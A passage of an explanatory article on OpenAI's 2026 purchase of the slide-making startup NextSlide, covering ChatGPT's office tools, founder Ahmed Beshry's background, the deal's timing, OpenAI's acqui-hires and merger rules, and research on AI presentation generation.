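# OpenAI's purchase of NextSlide and the office suite inside ChatGPT

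## What are ChatGPT, an office suite and an AI presentation maker?

On August 8, 2026, Ahmed Beshry announced that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had bought NextSlide, the startup he founded. NextSlide's software turned notes and documents into presentations. Verdict reported that the deal had closed earlier that year, and the startup's team now works on ChatGPT.

### Office suites

An office suite is a set of programs that share files and accounts, nearly always including a word processor for text, a spreadsheet for tables and calculations, and a presentation program for slides. The programs look alike, and material moves easily between them, so a sales table in the spreadsheet can become a chart on a slide. Microsoft Office, released on October 1, 1990, bundled Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which had first come out separately in the 1980s. The current subscription version is called Microsoft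 365.

PowerPoint is the program in Microsoft's suite for making presentations, or decks, which consist of slides. Each slide is a blank area where the user places objects such as text boxes, shapes, pictures, tables and charts. A template sets the fonts, colours and logo for the whole deck. Some decks accompany a talk, but many others circulate by email within an office, and colleagues read them much like reports.

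Microsoft Office began as software that people installed on their own computers. Files were stored on the computer's disk, and a colleague who wanted to comment on a presentation usually worked on a copy, so there could soon be several versions. Google's suite, Google Workspace, runs in a web browser and includes Docs, Sheets and Slides. Google's servers hold one copy of each file, and several people can edit it at the same time.

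The two designs have since moved closer together. PowerPoint now comes as both an installed program and a browser version. Microsoft's guide for people leaving Google's program, *Switch to PowerPoint for the web from Slides*, explains comments, a chat window for people editing the same file, and the list of earlier versions. PowerPoint still retains some of its older design. According to Microsoft's *Work together on PowerPoint presentations*, it can highlight a colleague's changes only if the deck is stored in OneDrive or SharePoint, the company's online storage services, and the colleague uses the browser version or a recent enough subscription version.

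Browser suites also make it easier for new companies to enter the field. The owner of a popular website such as ChatGPT can add a document editor to it, and visitors don't have to install anything.

### ChatGPT, from chatbot to agent

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, founded in 2015. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a chatbot, which is a program that people converse with in writing. ChatGPT runs on a language model, software that has learned to write replies by training on a very large amount of text. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free research preview and highlighted its dialogue format, which let users ask follow-up questions. Four years later, the company counted 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

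A chatbot in this original sense gives answers, and the user acts on them. UCSF, a health sciences university in San Francisco, has instructions for improving lecture slides with a version of ChatGPT that works this way. The lecturer uploads a PowerPoint file and asks for feedback on its organization and clarity. ChatGPT returns comments, and the lecturer makes each change by hand in PowerPoint, because the version UCSF offers can analyze slides but cannot create or edit them.

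An agent is an AI system that uses tools and files to carry out a task in many steps, rather than just answering a question. *What is ChatGPT Codex?* (2026) introduces Codex, OpenAI's agent for software development and other work with files. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT helps people think about their work, while Codex lets them "hand off parts of the work itself". The company then put Codex technology into ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks that it launched on July 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), ChatGPT Work can gather information from a user's apps, break a project into smaller steps and work on it for hours to produce a document, a spreadsheet or slides.

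The agent can do this because it has tools that a plain chatbot lacks. *ChatGPT Work*, a support page from Chico State, a Californian university, lists the main ones: a place to run code, a browser that the agent operates, files that persist between sessions, and sub-agents that take on parts of a complex task. Because it can run code and keep files, the agent can produce a slide rather than just describe one, save it, and return to it when the user wants a change.

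*Get started with ChatGPT Work* (Stegall, 2026), a tutorial for OpenAI's training site, uses Chat and Work on the same material. The user collects a company's quarterly goals, results and team updates in one project. In Chat, the mode for conversation, the user asks about the biggest wins and misses and what to emphasize to leadership, and gets a quick summary. In Work, the user asks for the leadership presentation. The agent has to compare goals with results, explain what drove the differences, and build the deck in Google Slides with the company's template, citing every number and flagging anything that needs checking.

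The right mode for a job does not depend on the length of the source material. Stegall advises using Chat for a single focused question, even about a long report. OpenAI warns developers that longer or more complex tasks may take more time and use more credits, its units for measuring usage.

In Stegall's tutorial, the user still has to review the deck after the agent finishes it. The user picks a prominent number, asks where it came from and verifies it in the source, then checks the story, branding and legibility of the slides. The tutorial comes from OpenAI and uses the company's own sample files, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI intends people to use the agent than of how often the first deck is right.

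### AI presentation makers

An AI presentation maker is a program that turns source material, which can be anything from a one-line topic to a full research report, into a slide deck. According to Beshry, NextSlide took prompts (written instructions to an AI), notes, documents or research and produced "a polished, editable presentation".

An AI presentation maker does most of its work out of the user's sight, but the user usually has some say along the way. With GPT for Slides, which works inside Google Slides, the user gives a topic and can add notes, a full script or documents, then chooses an audience and a tone, according to the maker's listing on the Google Workspace Marketplace. The user then reviews an outline and picks a design, and the software builds the slides. The outline is a sensible place to check the structure, since reordering headings is much quicker than reordering slides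 that have already been laid out.

OpenAI's *Creating slides and docs* recommends checking a written document before turning it into slides. In its example, ChatGPT first turns the transcript of a weekly meeting into a document for the leadership. The user checks this document against the transcript, and only then asks for a deck based on it. Otherwise, an error in the document would pass into the slides, where readers are less likely to notice it in a short phrase or a chart.

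Users can also show ChatGPT what the result should look like, for example by giving it an existing deck as a model. In an example from OpenAI's guide *Creating and editing documents, spreadsheets, and presentations with ChatGPT Work*, ChatGPT keeps the deck's master slides (the layouts that govern all the others) and section order, but replaces the content with new customer research. The guide recommends stating what must stay unchanged, such as the branding or slide order.

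The deck an AI presentation maker produces may or may not be editable. In an editable deck, the user can change the text, shapes and charts one by one. In other decks, each slide is a flat picture, which can look just as good on a screen but has no editable text and no data behind its charts. Someone who finds a wrong date in a flat picture has to cover it up, remake the slide by hand, or ask the AI for a new picture and hope that nothing else on the slide changes. According to its maker, GPT for Slides avoids this problem by building every slide from ordinary text boxes, shapes, images and tables.

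Small corrections of this kind are a normal part of the work. In Stegall's tutorial, the user receives the first deck and then asks for half a dozen changes, including removing the table of contents, moving the main recommendation towards the front, and showing percentages to one decimal place. The user also asks for red only where something is off track, and for "customers" instead of "accounts" because the company prefers it. Stegall calls such preferences unwritten because a formal brand guide may leave them out. They tend to emerge when someone who knows the company reviews a draft.

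Jon Noronha, the founder of the presentation maker Gamma, told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in the interview *Scaling the ‘Cursor for Slides’ to $50M ARR* that users could go from a vague idea to a full rough draft. From then on, "their job was editing, not starting from scratch". Noronha has a product to sell, but his description matches OpenAI's own instructions, which all end with a person reviewing the file and asking for changes. If editing is the work that remains, a deck that nobody can edit saves far less work than it first appears to.

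### Three ways into office work

Office workers can use AI through an assistant that the suite's owner builds in, an add-in from another company, or a new suite designed around AI. All three may give the user a similar box for typing requests, but they differ in who controls the program around it.

Google has taken the first approach by connecting Gemini, its own AI, to Google Slides (TechBriefly, 2026). Microsoft does the same in PowerPoint with its assistant, Copilot. People who already use the suite keep their files where they are and don't have to learn a new program, and the suite's owner decides what the assistant can access.

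An add-in is software from another company that runs inside a program such as PowerPoint. OpenAI has offered one for PowerPoint since May 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for PowerPoint*, users find it in PowerPoint's add-in menu, sign in with a ChatGPT account, and type requests in a sidebar next to the slides. A typical request is to add a slide about risks after the market overview, matching the deck's style and leaving the neighbouring slides unchanged. The slides stay editable. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes, including when it edits or deletes content, and advises users to duplicate important files first.

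The maker of an add-in depends on another company's software. OpenAI distributes its PowerPoint add-in through Microsoft's marketplace, and the customer's agreements with Microsoft still govern the use of PowerPoint. OpenAI tells users that the marketplace's terms may also allow Microsoft to read the content of their PowerPoint files.

Space, the shared workspace that OpenAI added to ChatGPT on September 29, 2026, is an example of a new suite. *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) described the routine that Space is meant to end, in which people brainstorm in ChatGPT, paste the result into a document elsewhere, collect comments from colleagues, and go back to the chatbot for another round. In Space, the colleagues and the AI edit the same file, either in a document editor called Pages or in ChatGPT Slides, the presentation editor that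 OpenAI began to roll out on October 16. The maker of a new suite controls the whole program but has to persuade people to move away from their existing files and habits. *ChatGPT Slides is finally here* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Slides can export a deck as a PowerPoint file, so users can still go back to working in PowerPoint.

The Next Web's *OpenAI just bought a slide deck startup* argues that the contest depends on whether people would rather have AI in the tools they already use or replace those tools with something new, and it treats NextSlide as a small bet on replacement. That is a fair reading of the purchase, but it leaves out the ChatGPT add-in for PowerPoint, which OpenAI released months before it opened Space. OpenAI now offers both the add-in and Space, so it depends less on people choosing replacement than the article suggests.

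OpenAI is both extending Microsoft's program and competing with it. Microsoft has funded OpenAI since 2019, sells products that run on OpenAI's models, and has built the technology into Office, Windows and its search engine, Bing.

### Buying a company for its staff

A company that wants to build an office suite needs people who have made such software before, and it can get them by buying the startup where they work. Buying a company mainly to employ its staff is called an acqui-hire, from "acquisition" and "hire", though buyers do not always use the term themselves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires developer collaboration startup Multi* (2024) reports that an unnamed source told the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI's purchase of Multi, a five-person startup with a videoconferencing tool for programmers, was an acqui-hire.

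The case of Convogo, a startup that made software for executive coaches, is clearer because a spokesperson said OpenAI was hiring the team and not acquiring the company's technology (Bellan, 2026, *OpenAI to acquire the team behind executive coaching AI tool Convogo*). The Next Web groups NextSlide with similar deals and calls most of them "recruitment exercises with a product attached". Beshry's announcement fits that description, since he wrote that the team was now at OpenAI and gave no plans for the NextSlide product.

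## What did OpenAI buy, and when?

NextSlide was a young startup with one product. Little about it is public, and most of that comes from Beshry's farewell note on the company's website and his LinkedIn post.

### The product and the people behind it

According to Beshry, NextSlide's decks came with a complete line of argument and a finished layout, which saved users time on formatting. This description comes from *OpenAI收购了一家做PPT的创企，刚成立一年多* (2026), an article that the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 carried from the technology outlet Zhidongxi.

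*OpenAI Picks Up AI Presentation Creator NextSlide* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes Beshry as writing that the company began with the belief that "bringing an idea to life shouldn't depend on your ability to design slides". In his view, a good presentation had traditionally taken hours of work, design experience, or both. Verdict quotes him as saying that the goal was "never simply to generate slides faster", because he wanted more people to express their ideas visually. Most makers of AI presentation software could describe their goals this way. The quoted passages do not explain how NextSlide chose a layout, which file formats it could export, or what it cost.

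NextSlide's main attraction may have been its editable output. Powerdrill's *What Is NextSlide?* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells slide-making software, argues that many tools generate slides but far fewer return a deck that people can change "without fighting the layout". The post offers no test showing that NextSlide did this better than its competitors.

Little is known about the staff either. In his LinkedIn post, Beshry thanked two partners, Brandon M. and W. Matthew Dukes, who helped build NextSlide in its early days. It is unclear whether they were employees or whether they moved to OpenAI. Reports on the sale name no investors, funding rounds or business customers. The farewell note includes thanks to "everyone who created a deck", so the product had at least some users. Powerdrill says the product was not widely deployed among businesses. It gives no figures, but the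 claim is plausible for such a young company.

At least one business database describes an entirely different product from the one in Beshry's note. Signalbase's *OpenAI Acquires NextSlide to Streamline Presentations* (2026) describes NextSlide as a tool that lets several presenters control the same PowerPoint file, so that nobody has to ask a colleague to advance the slides. Signalbase bases its explanation of why OpenAI wanted the company on this description, but it may have confused the startup with another product of the same name.

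### Beshry's earlier companies

Before he turned to presentations, Beshry worked in retail technology. He co-founded QueueHop, a self-checkout company, and then Caper AI, where he ran the commercial side. Caper made shopping carts that could recognize what customers put in them. According to Bloomberg's *Instacart to Buy Smart Grocery Cart Startup in Biggest Deal Yet*, Caper was a New York company that started in 2016 and fitted its carts with cameras, weight sensors and a payment terminal.

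Cameras around the cart photographed each item, and an algorithm compared the pictures with a database of more than 20 million items, as Instacart explained when it welcomed the Caper team. Customers did not have to scan barcodes or weigh produce, and they could pay at the cart without waiting in line. A touchscreen helped them find their way around the shop and suggested products based on what was already in the cart. Caper also made convenience-store checkout counters that used cameras and a weight sensor in much the same way.

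Instacart, a grocery delivery company, announced in October 2021 that it was buying Caper. It paid $350 million in cash and stock, according to Bloomberg. Caper had raised $13 million before the sale, VentureBeat reported, so the price was about 27 times what investors had put in.

Stores were already using Caper's carts when Instacart bought the company. In its announcement, Instacart (2021) named Kroger and Wakefern in the United States and Sobeys in Canada among the users, and reported that the carts were the first in the United States to pass a federal evaluation of whether they could accurately sell goods priced by weight. In 2024, Instacart was testing the carts in more grocery stores and planned to distribute thousands by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2024).

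Beshry moved to Instacart with the deal and became a senior director of business development. According to his LinkedIn profile, he left in March 2025 and started NextSlide the following month.

His two sales were different. Instacart published a long announcement explaining the technology and kept installing the carts under the Caper name. NextSlide's product disappeared from its website, and the public learned of the sale months later.

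### When the deal closed

OpenAI bought NextSlide before August 2026, when the news came out. Beshry wrote on LinkedIn that the transaction had taken place "earlier this year" and described the team as already working at OpenAI. Some reports suggest that the purchase happened in August. The Next Web's headline says OpenAI "just" bought the startup, while Signalbase dates the acquisition to August 8 and describes the team's move to OpenAI as still to come.

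Beshry's LinkedIn profile is the best clue to a more exact date. 凤凰网 reports that the profile lists him as founder and chief executive of NextSlide from April 2025 to March 2026, and at OpenAI from March 2026. The article infers that the purchase closed around March, and adds that neither company has published a date.

This inference is reasonable but not certain. LinkedIn users enter their own job dates, the record gives only the month, and a founder may start work at the buyer before or after the sale closes. By his own account, Beshry changed employers in March, and the sale probably closed around then.

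This date fits Beshry's thanks to Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, for recognizing the value of NextSlide's vision and welcoming the team. *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that Simo was running much of the company in March but went on medical leave in April. She more likely welcomed the team before her leave than during it, although she could have approved the purchase well before it closed.

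If the sale happened earlier, NextSlide was also younger when it was sold than most reports suggest. The Next Web reports that it was founded in mid-2025 and was roughly a year old when it was sold. By the LinkedIn dates, it was about eleven months old when Beshry moved to OpenAI. His phrase "a little over a year ago" counts back from the August announcement, which came several months after the sale.

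The purchase date affects whether the NextSlide team could have contributed to OpenAI's PowerPoint add-in and ChatGPT Work. If the team arrived in March, it joined about two months before the add-in's release and about four months before ChatGPT Work launched. A purchase in August would have come too late for either. Beshry has not said which parts of ChatGPT his team works on.

### How the news came out

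Beshry was the first to announce the sale publicly, in a LinkedIn post. PYMNTS dates the post to Friday, August 7, and 凤凰网 dates it to August 8, probably because of the time difference, since noon on Friday in California is already Saturday morning in Beijing. TechCrunch reported the sale on August 8, and other outlets followed over the next few days, relying mainly on Beshry's post and the note on NextSlide's website.

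The many reports have essentially one source, Beshry. The note, the post and the employment record all come from him. He is well placed to know whether he sold his company, and OpenAI could easily have denied a false claim, so there is little reason to doubt the sale itself. His word is weaker evidence for matters he mentions only briefly, such as why OpenAI wanted the startup.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced the purchase itself. Powerdrill looked for an announcement on August 12 and found none, and OpenAI seems to have published no statement about the deal since. OpenAI does publicize some of its smaller purchases. On April 2, 2026, shortly after the NextSlide deal probably closed, OpenAI (2026) announced on its website that it had bought TBPN, a talk show about technology and business, and published a message from Simo to the staff.

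It is unclear why the NextSlide deal went unannounced for months. Beshry said the announcement was coming a few months late, but that statement gives no reason for the delay. Powerdrill argues that a delay like this usually points to the purchase of a team rather than the launch of a product. The empty website would fit that explanation, but Powerdrill's post cites no other cases to show that the pattern is usual.

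### The connection to Fidji Simo

Simo was Instacart's chief executive when it bought Beshry's company Caper in October 2021, and said in the announcement that she was "thrilled to welcome the Caper AI team". Beshry then worked at Instacart for more than three years.

Their paths crossed again at OpenAI. In May 2025, the month after Beshry started NextSlide, *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Simo would head a new applications division. She ran product and business there and was effectively the company's second in command, according to The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*. By the time OpenAI bought NextSlide, she could therefore influence which products the company developed and which teams it brought in.

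Simo no longer held that post when Beshry thanked her in August. On July 9, after three months of medical leave, she announced that she would become a part-time adviser instead of returning to her full-time role. Hinchliffe gives Simo's last title as "CEO, AGI deployment" and says she was responsible for more than half of OpenAI's workforce.

There is no public account of who approached whom, or whether NextSlide had other offers. Simo may have arranged the purchase. She had seen Beshry sell one company and integrate it into a larger one, which may well have made a young startup with few public customers easier to trust. Beshry thanked her for believing in the idea and welcoming the team, but Simo could have done both without proposing the deal.

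### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company has published financial terms, and Powerdrill advises treating any figure in circulation as an estimate. The $350 million paid for Caper is not a useful guide to NextSlide's price, because Caper was about five years old and had equipment in several large retailers' shops.

Beshry doesn't say how many people are on "the NextSlide team", and it is unclear whether the two early partners he thanks belong to it. The size matters because two or three people would mainly add experience to an existing group at OpenAI, whereas a larger team could take charge of a product.

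**The technology.** Pulse 2.0's *NextSlide Team Joins OpenAI To Help Build ChatGPT* notes that the announcement did not specify how the move was structured. OpenAI could have bought the whole company, including its code, bought only some of its assets, or hired the staff under some other agreement. Signalbase says the deal brings the startup's technology into OpenAI's products, but it describes the wrong product and cites no evidence.

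OpenAI launched ChatGPT Slides in October. Gangwar reported that it can build a presentation from a conversation, files or an outline, which resembles what NextSlide offered. But many AI presentation makers accept similar material, so the resemblance does not show that OpenAI reused NextSlide's code.

**Users' accounts and files.** In August, Powerdrill found that NextSlide's website had a notice saying NextSlide was joining OpenAI, but no product page or instructions for moving to another service. NextSlide may have written to its users privately, but it has not said publicly when the product stopped working, how long users had to save their decks, or whether it deleted their uploaded notes and documents or passed them to OpenAI.

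## Why does OpenAI buy small startups, and what becomes of their products?

NextSlide is one of more than a dozen companies that OpenAI bought or agreed to buy in 2026. Most of the others were small too, and several told users far more about the future of their products than Beshry did.

### How an acqui-hire works

In a typical acqui-hire, the startup has a good team but doubtful prospects on its own. The buyer interviews the staff, decides whom it wants, and offers a sum that covers both the price of the company and pay for the employees who move.

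When a startup is sold, its shareholders receive the payment. Startup investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees get anything. If investors put $5 million into a startup for a fifth of its shares, and a buyer later pays $6 million for it, the investors take $5 million under typical terms. The founders and employees share the remaining $1 million, although they own four fifths of the company.

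Staff who join the buyer often receive their part as shares in the buyer, in instalments over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the remaining instalments. Founders may have to accept a similar condition on part of the price for their shares in the startup. Since investors get nothing from the staff's part, they and the founders can disagree about how to divide the total.

OpenAI has paid for several companies with its own shares. A source told Bellan that the Convogo deal was all stock. When OpenAI agreed to buy Statsig, whose software tests new product features on selected users, SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that OpenAI paid no premium, and took this as a sign that Statsig and its investors expected OpenAI's value to keep rising. Small purchases now dilute existing shareholders very little. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in spring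 2026, so $100 million in shares would be about 0.012% of the company.

Whether the buyer gets a startup's code depends on the deal. If it buys the whole company, it gets the code and customer contracts, along with the debts. When the buyer only hires the staff, the code stays with the old company, which then has nobody to maintain it and usually closes the product.

An acqui-hire brings in a group that already works well together. Ordinary recruitment would seem cheaper, but it brings in people one at a time, and some of the best may not want to leave their colleagues. An acqui-hire also gives the startup's investors something, whereas recruiting the whole staff would leave them with an empty company and perhaps a reason to sue. However, the buyer may pay for some people it would not have hired individually, and it is unclear whether acqui-hires work out better than other hiring.

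### How many companies OpenAI has bought

OpenAI bought 17 companies in the three years to March 2026, according to figures from the business database Crunchbase in Pipeline Road's *OpenAI's 2026 Acquisitions Approach 2025 Levels* (2026). Eight of the purchases came in 2025 and six in the first quarter of 2026. PitchBook, another database, has a similar count. Bellan reported in January that Convogo was the ninth purchase within a year, according to PitchBook.

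At least ten more deals have become public since then. In April, OpenAI bought the talk show TBPN and the personal finance app Hiro. In June, it agreed to buy Ona, whose technology gives Codex a suitable environment for long tasks (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex*). In July, OpenAI's deployment arm, which helps businesses adopt AI, was buying the applied-AI firm Northslope, the arm's second purchase since May (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*).

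The teams behind NextSlide and Instant, which ran a database service for app developers, announced their moves to OpenAI in August. On October 20, OpenAI announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio, whose platform helps drug companies coordinate their development work. Pierre Computer, a maker of programming tools, followed on November 4. A week later, Kervin (2026) reported the latest of the ten in *OpenAI acquires Odessia, a travel startup built with AI agents*.

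An eleventh deal, for the AI camera startup Glass Imaging, is less certain. *OpenAI reportedly buys AI camera startup Glass Imaging for more than $300M* (Riley, 2026) is based on a report in The Wall Street Journal, and neither company had confirmed the purchase. The total by early December is 27 companies, or 28 with Glass Imaging. OpenAI bought or agreed to buy 16 or 17 of them in 2026, about twice as many as in all of 2025.

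Such counts can miss deals. OpenAI probably bought NextSlide around March, but nobody announced the purchase until August, so Crunchbase's March figures almost certainly left it out. OpenAI may also have bought other teams whose founders have never posted about the sale.

The databases can also overcount acquisitions. SignalBase's *OpenAI Acquires Rain AI in Undisclosed Deal* (2026) records the purchase of Rain AI, a chip startup in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. But Palazzolo's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* reports that OpenAI bought only patents from the startup, after an attempt to buy the whole company failed. SignalBase may have mistaken the patent purchase for an acquisition of the company, so the total given here excludes Rain AI.

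### What happened to the products

According to Bellan, OpenAI had merged the product into its own software or shut it down in nearly all of the nine purchases that PitchBook counted. The table compares six deals, including two very large ones. The details on Hiro come from Banking Dive, and those on the maker of Sky come from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Apple Employees* (2025). The reported price of Torch comes from Malik's *OpenAI’s Torch Acquisition Adds To A Busy M&A Push* (2026).

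| Startup and product | Date | Size and price | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convogo: reports for executive coaches | January 2026 | Three founders; paid in stock, amount undisclosed | Closed; OpenAI did not buy the technology |
| Hiro: personal finance adviser | April 2026 | Clients with over $1 billion in assets; price undisclosed | Closed on April 20, 2026 |
| Torch: health technology | January 2026 | Reportedly $100 million | Technology and team went to ChatGPT Health |
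| Software Applications: Sky, an AI interface for the Mac | October 2025 | About a dozen staff; price undisclosed | OpenAI planned to build the technology into ChatGPT |
| Statsig: tests of new software features | September 2025 | 155 employees; $1.1 billion | Code and customers went to Amplitude in May 2026 |
| io: consumer devices | May 2025 | $6.5 billion in stock | Devices still in development in September 2026 |

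Hiro's users could export their data until May 13, about three weeks after the app closed. Hiro would then delete all personal information, and none of it would go to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI acquires AI finance startup Hiro which built a personal AI CFO*. TechRound's *Which startups have OpenAI acquired so far* (2025) reported that Roi, another personal finance app, had closed and deleted its customers' data after OpenAI bought it in October 2025.

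Instant, a team of four, is giving its users much more time. Its cloud service stopped taking new customers in August 2026 but will run until August 31, 2027, and backups will stay available for another year. Instant promised refunds to recent subscribers and wrote a guide to running the software on other servers. They can do this because the code is open source, so anyone may use and change it. More than 17,000 users had built 400,000 apps with Instant. An app that stores its data there would stop working if the service shut down suddenly, so its developer needs more notice than a user of a budgeting app.

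When OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, it promised in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that the startup would "continue operating independently". Statsig told customers not to worry and said it would keep investing in its main products. Eight months later, on May 5, 2026, the analytics company Amplitude announced a partnership with Statsig, according to Convert's *Statsig moves to Amplitude*. MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* explains that Amplitude took over the code and the customers, while OpenAI kept the engineers and statisticians who had built the product.

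Alex Atzberger, the chief executive of Optimizely, a competitor, called the result "a race car without a driver". He would like to win those customers, but his objection has some force because Amplitude now has to maintain a large, complicated product without the people who know it best.

Software developers have had better assurances. Astral, which makes tools for the programming language Python, agreed to join OpenAI in March 2026. Its founder, Charlie Marsh, said that OpenAI would keep supporting the company's open-source tools, according to LexisNexis' *OpenAI to buy Python toolmaker and revamp ChatGPT* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI made a similar promise about Promptfoo's open-source software for testing AI systems. The Statsig case is a reason to treat such promises with caution, but if OpenAI stopped supporting Astral's tools, the open-source licence would allow other programmers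 to continue developing them.

TBPN is unusual among these purchases because it was meant to continue under its own name. OpenAI promised the hosts control over guests and editorial decisions. The show's advertising business is to wind down, even though it was profitable and hoped to bring in $15 million in 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Axios. OpenAI evidently wanted the show more for its audience and its hosts' communication skills than for its income.

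### Do the purchases bring speed and skill?

The main argument for these deals is that OpenAI is entering many fields at once and has few experienced people in some of them. An existing team can start work within weeks, and OpenAI can judge its ability by the product it has built.

In some cases OpenAI had also used the startup's product before buying the company. It was a customer of Statsig and of Neptune, which made tools for monitoring the training of AI models and which OpenAI bought in December 2025. Deutscher (2026) explained in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* that two of Pierre's open-source libraries were already part of Codex, where they help programmers browse folders and see which lines of code have changed. OpenAI therefore had better evidence of these teams' abilities than it could get from job interviews.

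The table is good evidence for the claim about skill. OpenAI wanted the people at Convogo and Statsig enough to do without their products. It never took Convogo's technology, and it gave up Statsig's code and customers but kept the staff. Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, became OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications. With Torch and Sky, OpenAI wanted the technology as well as the people.

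The evidence that these purchases help OpenAI release products faster is weaker. Sixteen months after OpenAI agreed to buy io, the devices were still in development. Hardware takes longer than software, so the io purchase is little evidence of what a small software team can do. A fairer test would compare the time from each purchase to the new team's first feature, but OpenAI seldom says who built a feature. OpenAI had already been working on financial tools for ChatGPT before Hiro's team arrived, according to The Decoder, so a quick release after that purchase would be partly the result of earlier work.

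### Do they remove rivals and strand users?

A company can also buy a startup to stop it from becoming a competitor. Economists call a purchase a "killer acquisition" when the buyer shuts down a product that might have competed with its own.

Few of the deals in the table fit this description. Convogo's reports for executive coaches were no threat to ChatGPT, and io had nothing on sale. OpenAI passed Statsig's product on to another company, which it would probably not have done with a competitor it feared. Torch and Sky were closer to OpenAI's plans, but OpenAI intended to use their technology. Hiro is the best match, because it offered financial advice from an AI, OpenAI was developing something similar, and the app closed. But people who want help with their budgets still have many other apps.

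The number of purchases is a more serious concern. A single startup with a dozen employees rarely matters to competition, but one of 28 might have grown into an important company, and nobody can know which because the teams now work for OpenAI.

OpenAI's purchases can also affect competitors that are customers of the startups it buys. Pierre's paying customers include Lovable, an AI startup that used its storage service to cut code retrieval time by about 70%, according to Deutscher. Lovable's product builds software from written instructions, which Codex can also do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026) reports that customers can keep using the service after the deal closes, while OpenAI brings its features into Codex. The article does not specify how long the service is guaranteed to continue.

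The complaint about stranded users is easier to prove. Users of Convogo, Hiro and Roi lost the product, and Instant's users will have to move their apps. Some of these startups might have failed anyway, in which case the sale may have been more orderly for users than a bankruptcy. The different notice periods suggest that much of the harm is avoidable, since Instant found a way to keep its service running for a year even though it has only four employees.

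### What merger rules say about small deals

American law bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, whatever their size. But companies generally have to notify the authorities in advance only if a deal's value exceeds a threshold, which was about $126 million in 2025 and is about $134 million in 2026. They then normally have to wait 30 days before closing. Statsig and io were far above the threshold, while Torch was below it if the reported price is right.

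Pierre's price is undisclosed, but the deal cannot close until the companies receive regulatory approvals, according to Newsroom America. That condition could mean the price is above the threshold for notifying regulators, but it is weak evidence because lawyers often include such conditions routinely.

In the European Union, the main test is sales. The European Commission reviews the largest mergers, and both sets of its thresholds require at least two of the companies involved to each have annual EU sales of more than €100 million. A startup with few customers is therefore exempt even if its price is very high. Some member states have their own rules for smaller deals. Germany and Austria also consider the price, and Italy and Denmark can review certain deals below their normal thresholds.

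Hiring deals are harder to classify, because hiring people does not in itself involve buying shares or assets. In the best-known European case, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection in 2024 and licensed its models. The European Commission considered the arrangement equivalent to a merger, but had to drop the matter after the EU's highest court ruled in a different case that national authorities cannot refer deals to the Commission if they have no power to review them themselves. So a hiring deal can count as a merger in the EU, but regulators may lack the power to review a small one.

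The *M&A Annual Review 2025* from the law firm Morrison Foerster reports that regulators in the United States and Europe have scrutinized purchases of this kind, especially those by large technology companies. It advises buyers to check competition law carefully even when they do not take control of the startup.

American regulators can also challenge a purchase years later, though an important attempt failed in November 2025. The Federal Trade Commission wanted Meta, the owner of Facebook, to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that it had bought them in 2012 and 2014 to get rid of competitors. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency because it had not shown that Meta still held a monopoly in social networking. A similar case over one of OpenAI's small purchases would be even harder to win, because Instagram already had tens of millions of users when Facebook bought it, even though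 it had only 13 employees.

### What this record suggests about NextSlide

NextSlide is most like Hiro and Convogo. All three were young companies with a specialized product, and their teams moved to OpenAI while their products disappeared. NextSlide is therefore unlikely to return under its own name, and its users are more likely to find the team's work in ChatGPT.

The other deals reveal little about what OpenAI paid for NextSlide. Torch reportedly cost $100 million, but neither Convogo nor Hiro has disclosed a price, and a small team can be worth a lot to a buyer that urgently needs its skills. The lack of a public merger filing doesn't help in estimating the price either, because American authorities keep most notifications confidential. The purchase may well have been too small to require one.

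It is also impossible to tell from these cases whether OpenAI uses NextSlide's code. OpenAI wanted the technology of Torch and Sky but did not take Convogo's, though all three were small purchases. There is little evidence that OpenAI bought NextSlide to remove a competitor. PowerPoint, Google Slides and many AI presentation makers remain available, and a startup less than a year old would have been an unlikely first target.

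## How does AI turn notes into an editable presentation, and how good is the result?

NextSlide's exact method for building a deck is not public, but researchers have described many similar systems in detail. Most of them work in roughly the same order. A language model reads the sources and writes an outline, then the software chooses a layout for each slide and adds the text, charts and images. The more thorough systems also turn the finished slides into pictures, check them for faults and fix them.

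### Reading the sources and writing an outline

The software first converts the sources into text that a language model can read, often saving figures and tables separately for reuse. The sources can be long. In the 238 realistic slide-making tasks in *PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the background material averages about 34 pages per task. A 20-slide deck has room for only a small part of that, so the software has to select what to leave out when it creates the outline.

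*SlideLab* (Vats, Sharma and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into conference talks. One agent reads every section, figure and table and drafts several outlines, and a different model picks the one that flows best. For each slide, the outline gives a title, a one-sentence takeaway, the figures to show and the part of the paper it comes from, which helps anyone who later checks the deck know where to look.

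Planning makes a large difference. When Vats and colleagues removed the planning step from SlideLab, its overall score fell from 0.70 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, a bigger drop than for any other part they removed. In *PPTAgent*, Zheng, Guan and colleagues (2025) had found a similar effect in an older system, whose decks scored 3.36 out of 5 for coherence without an outline and 4.48 with one.

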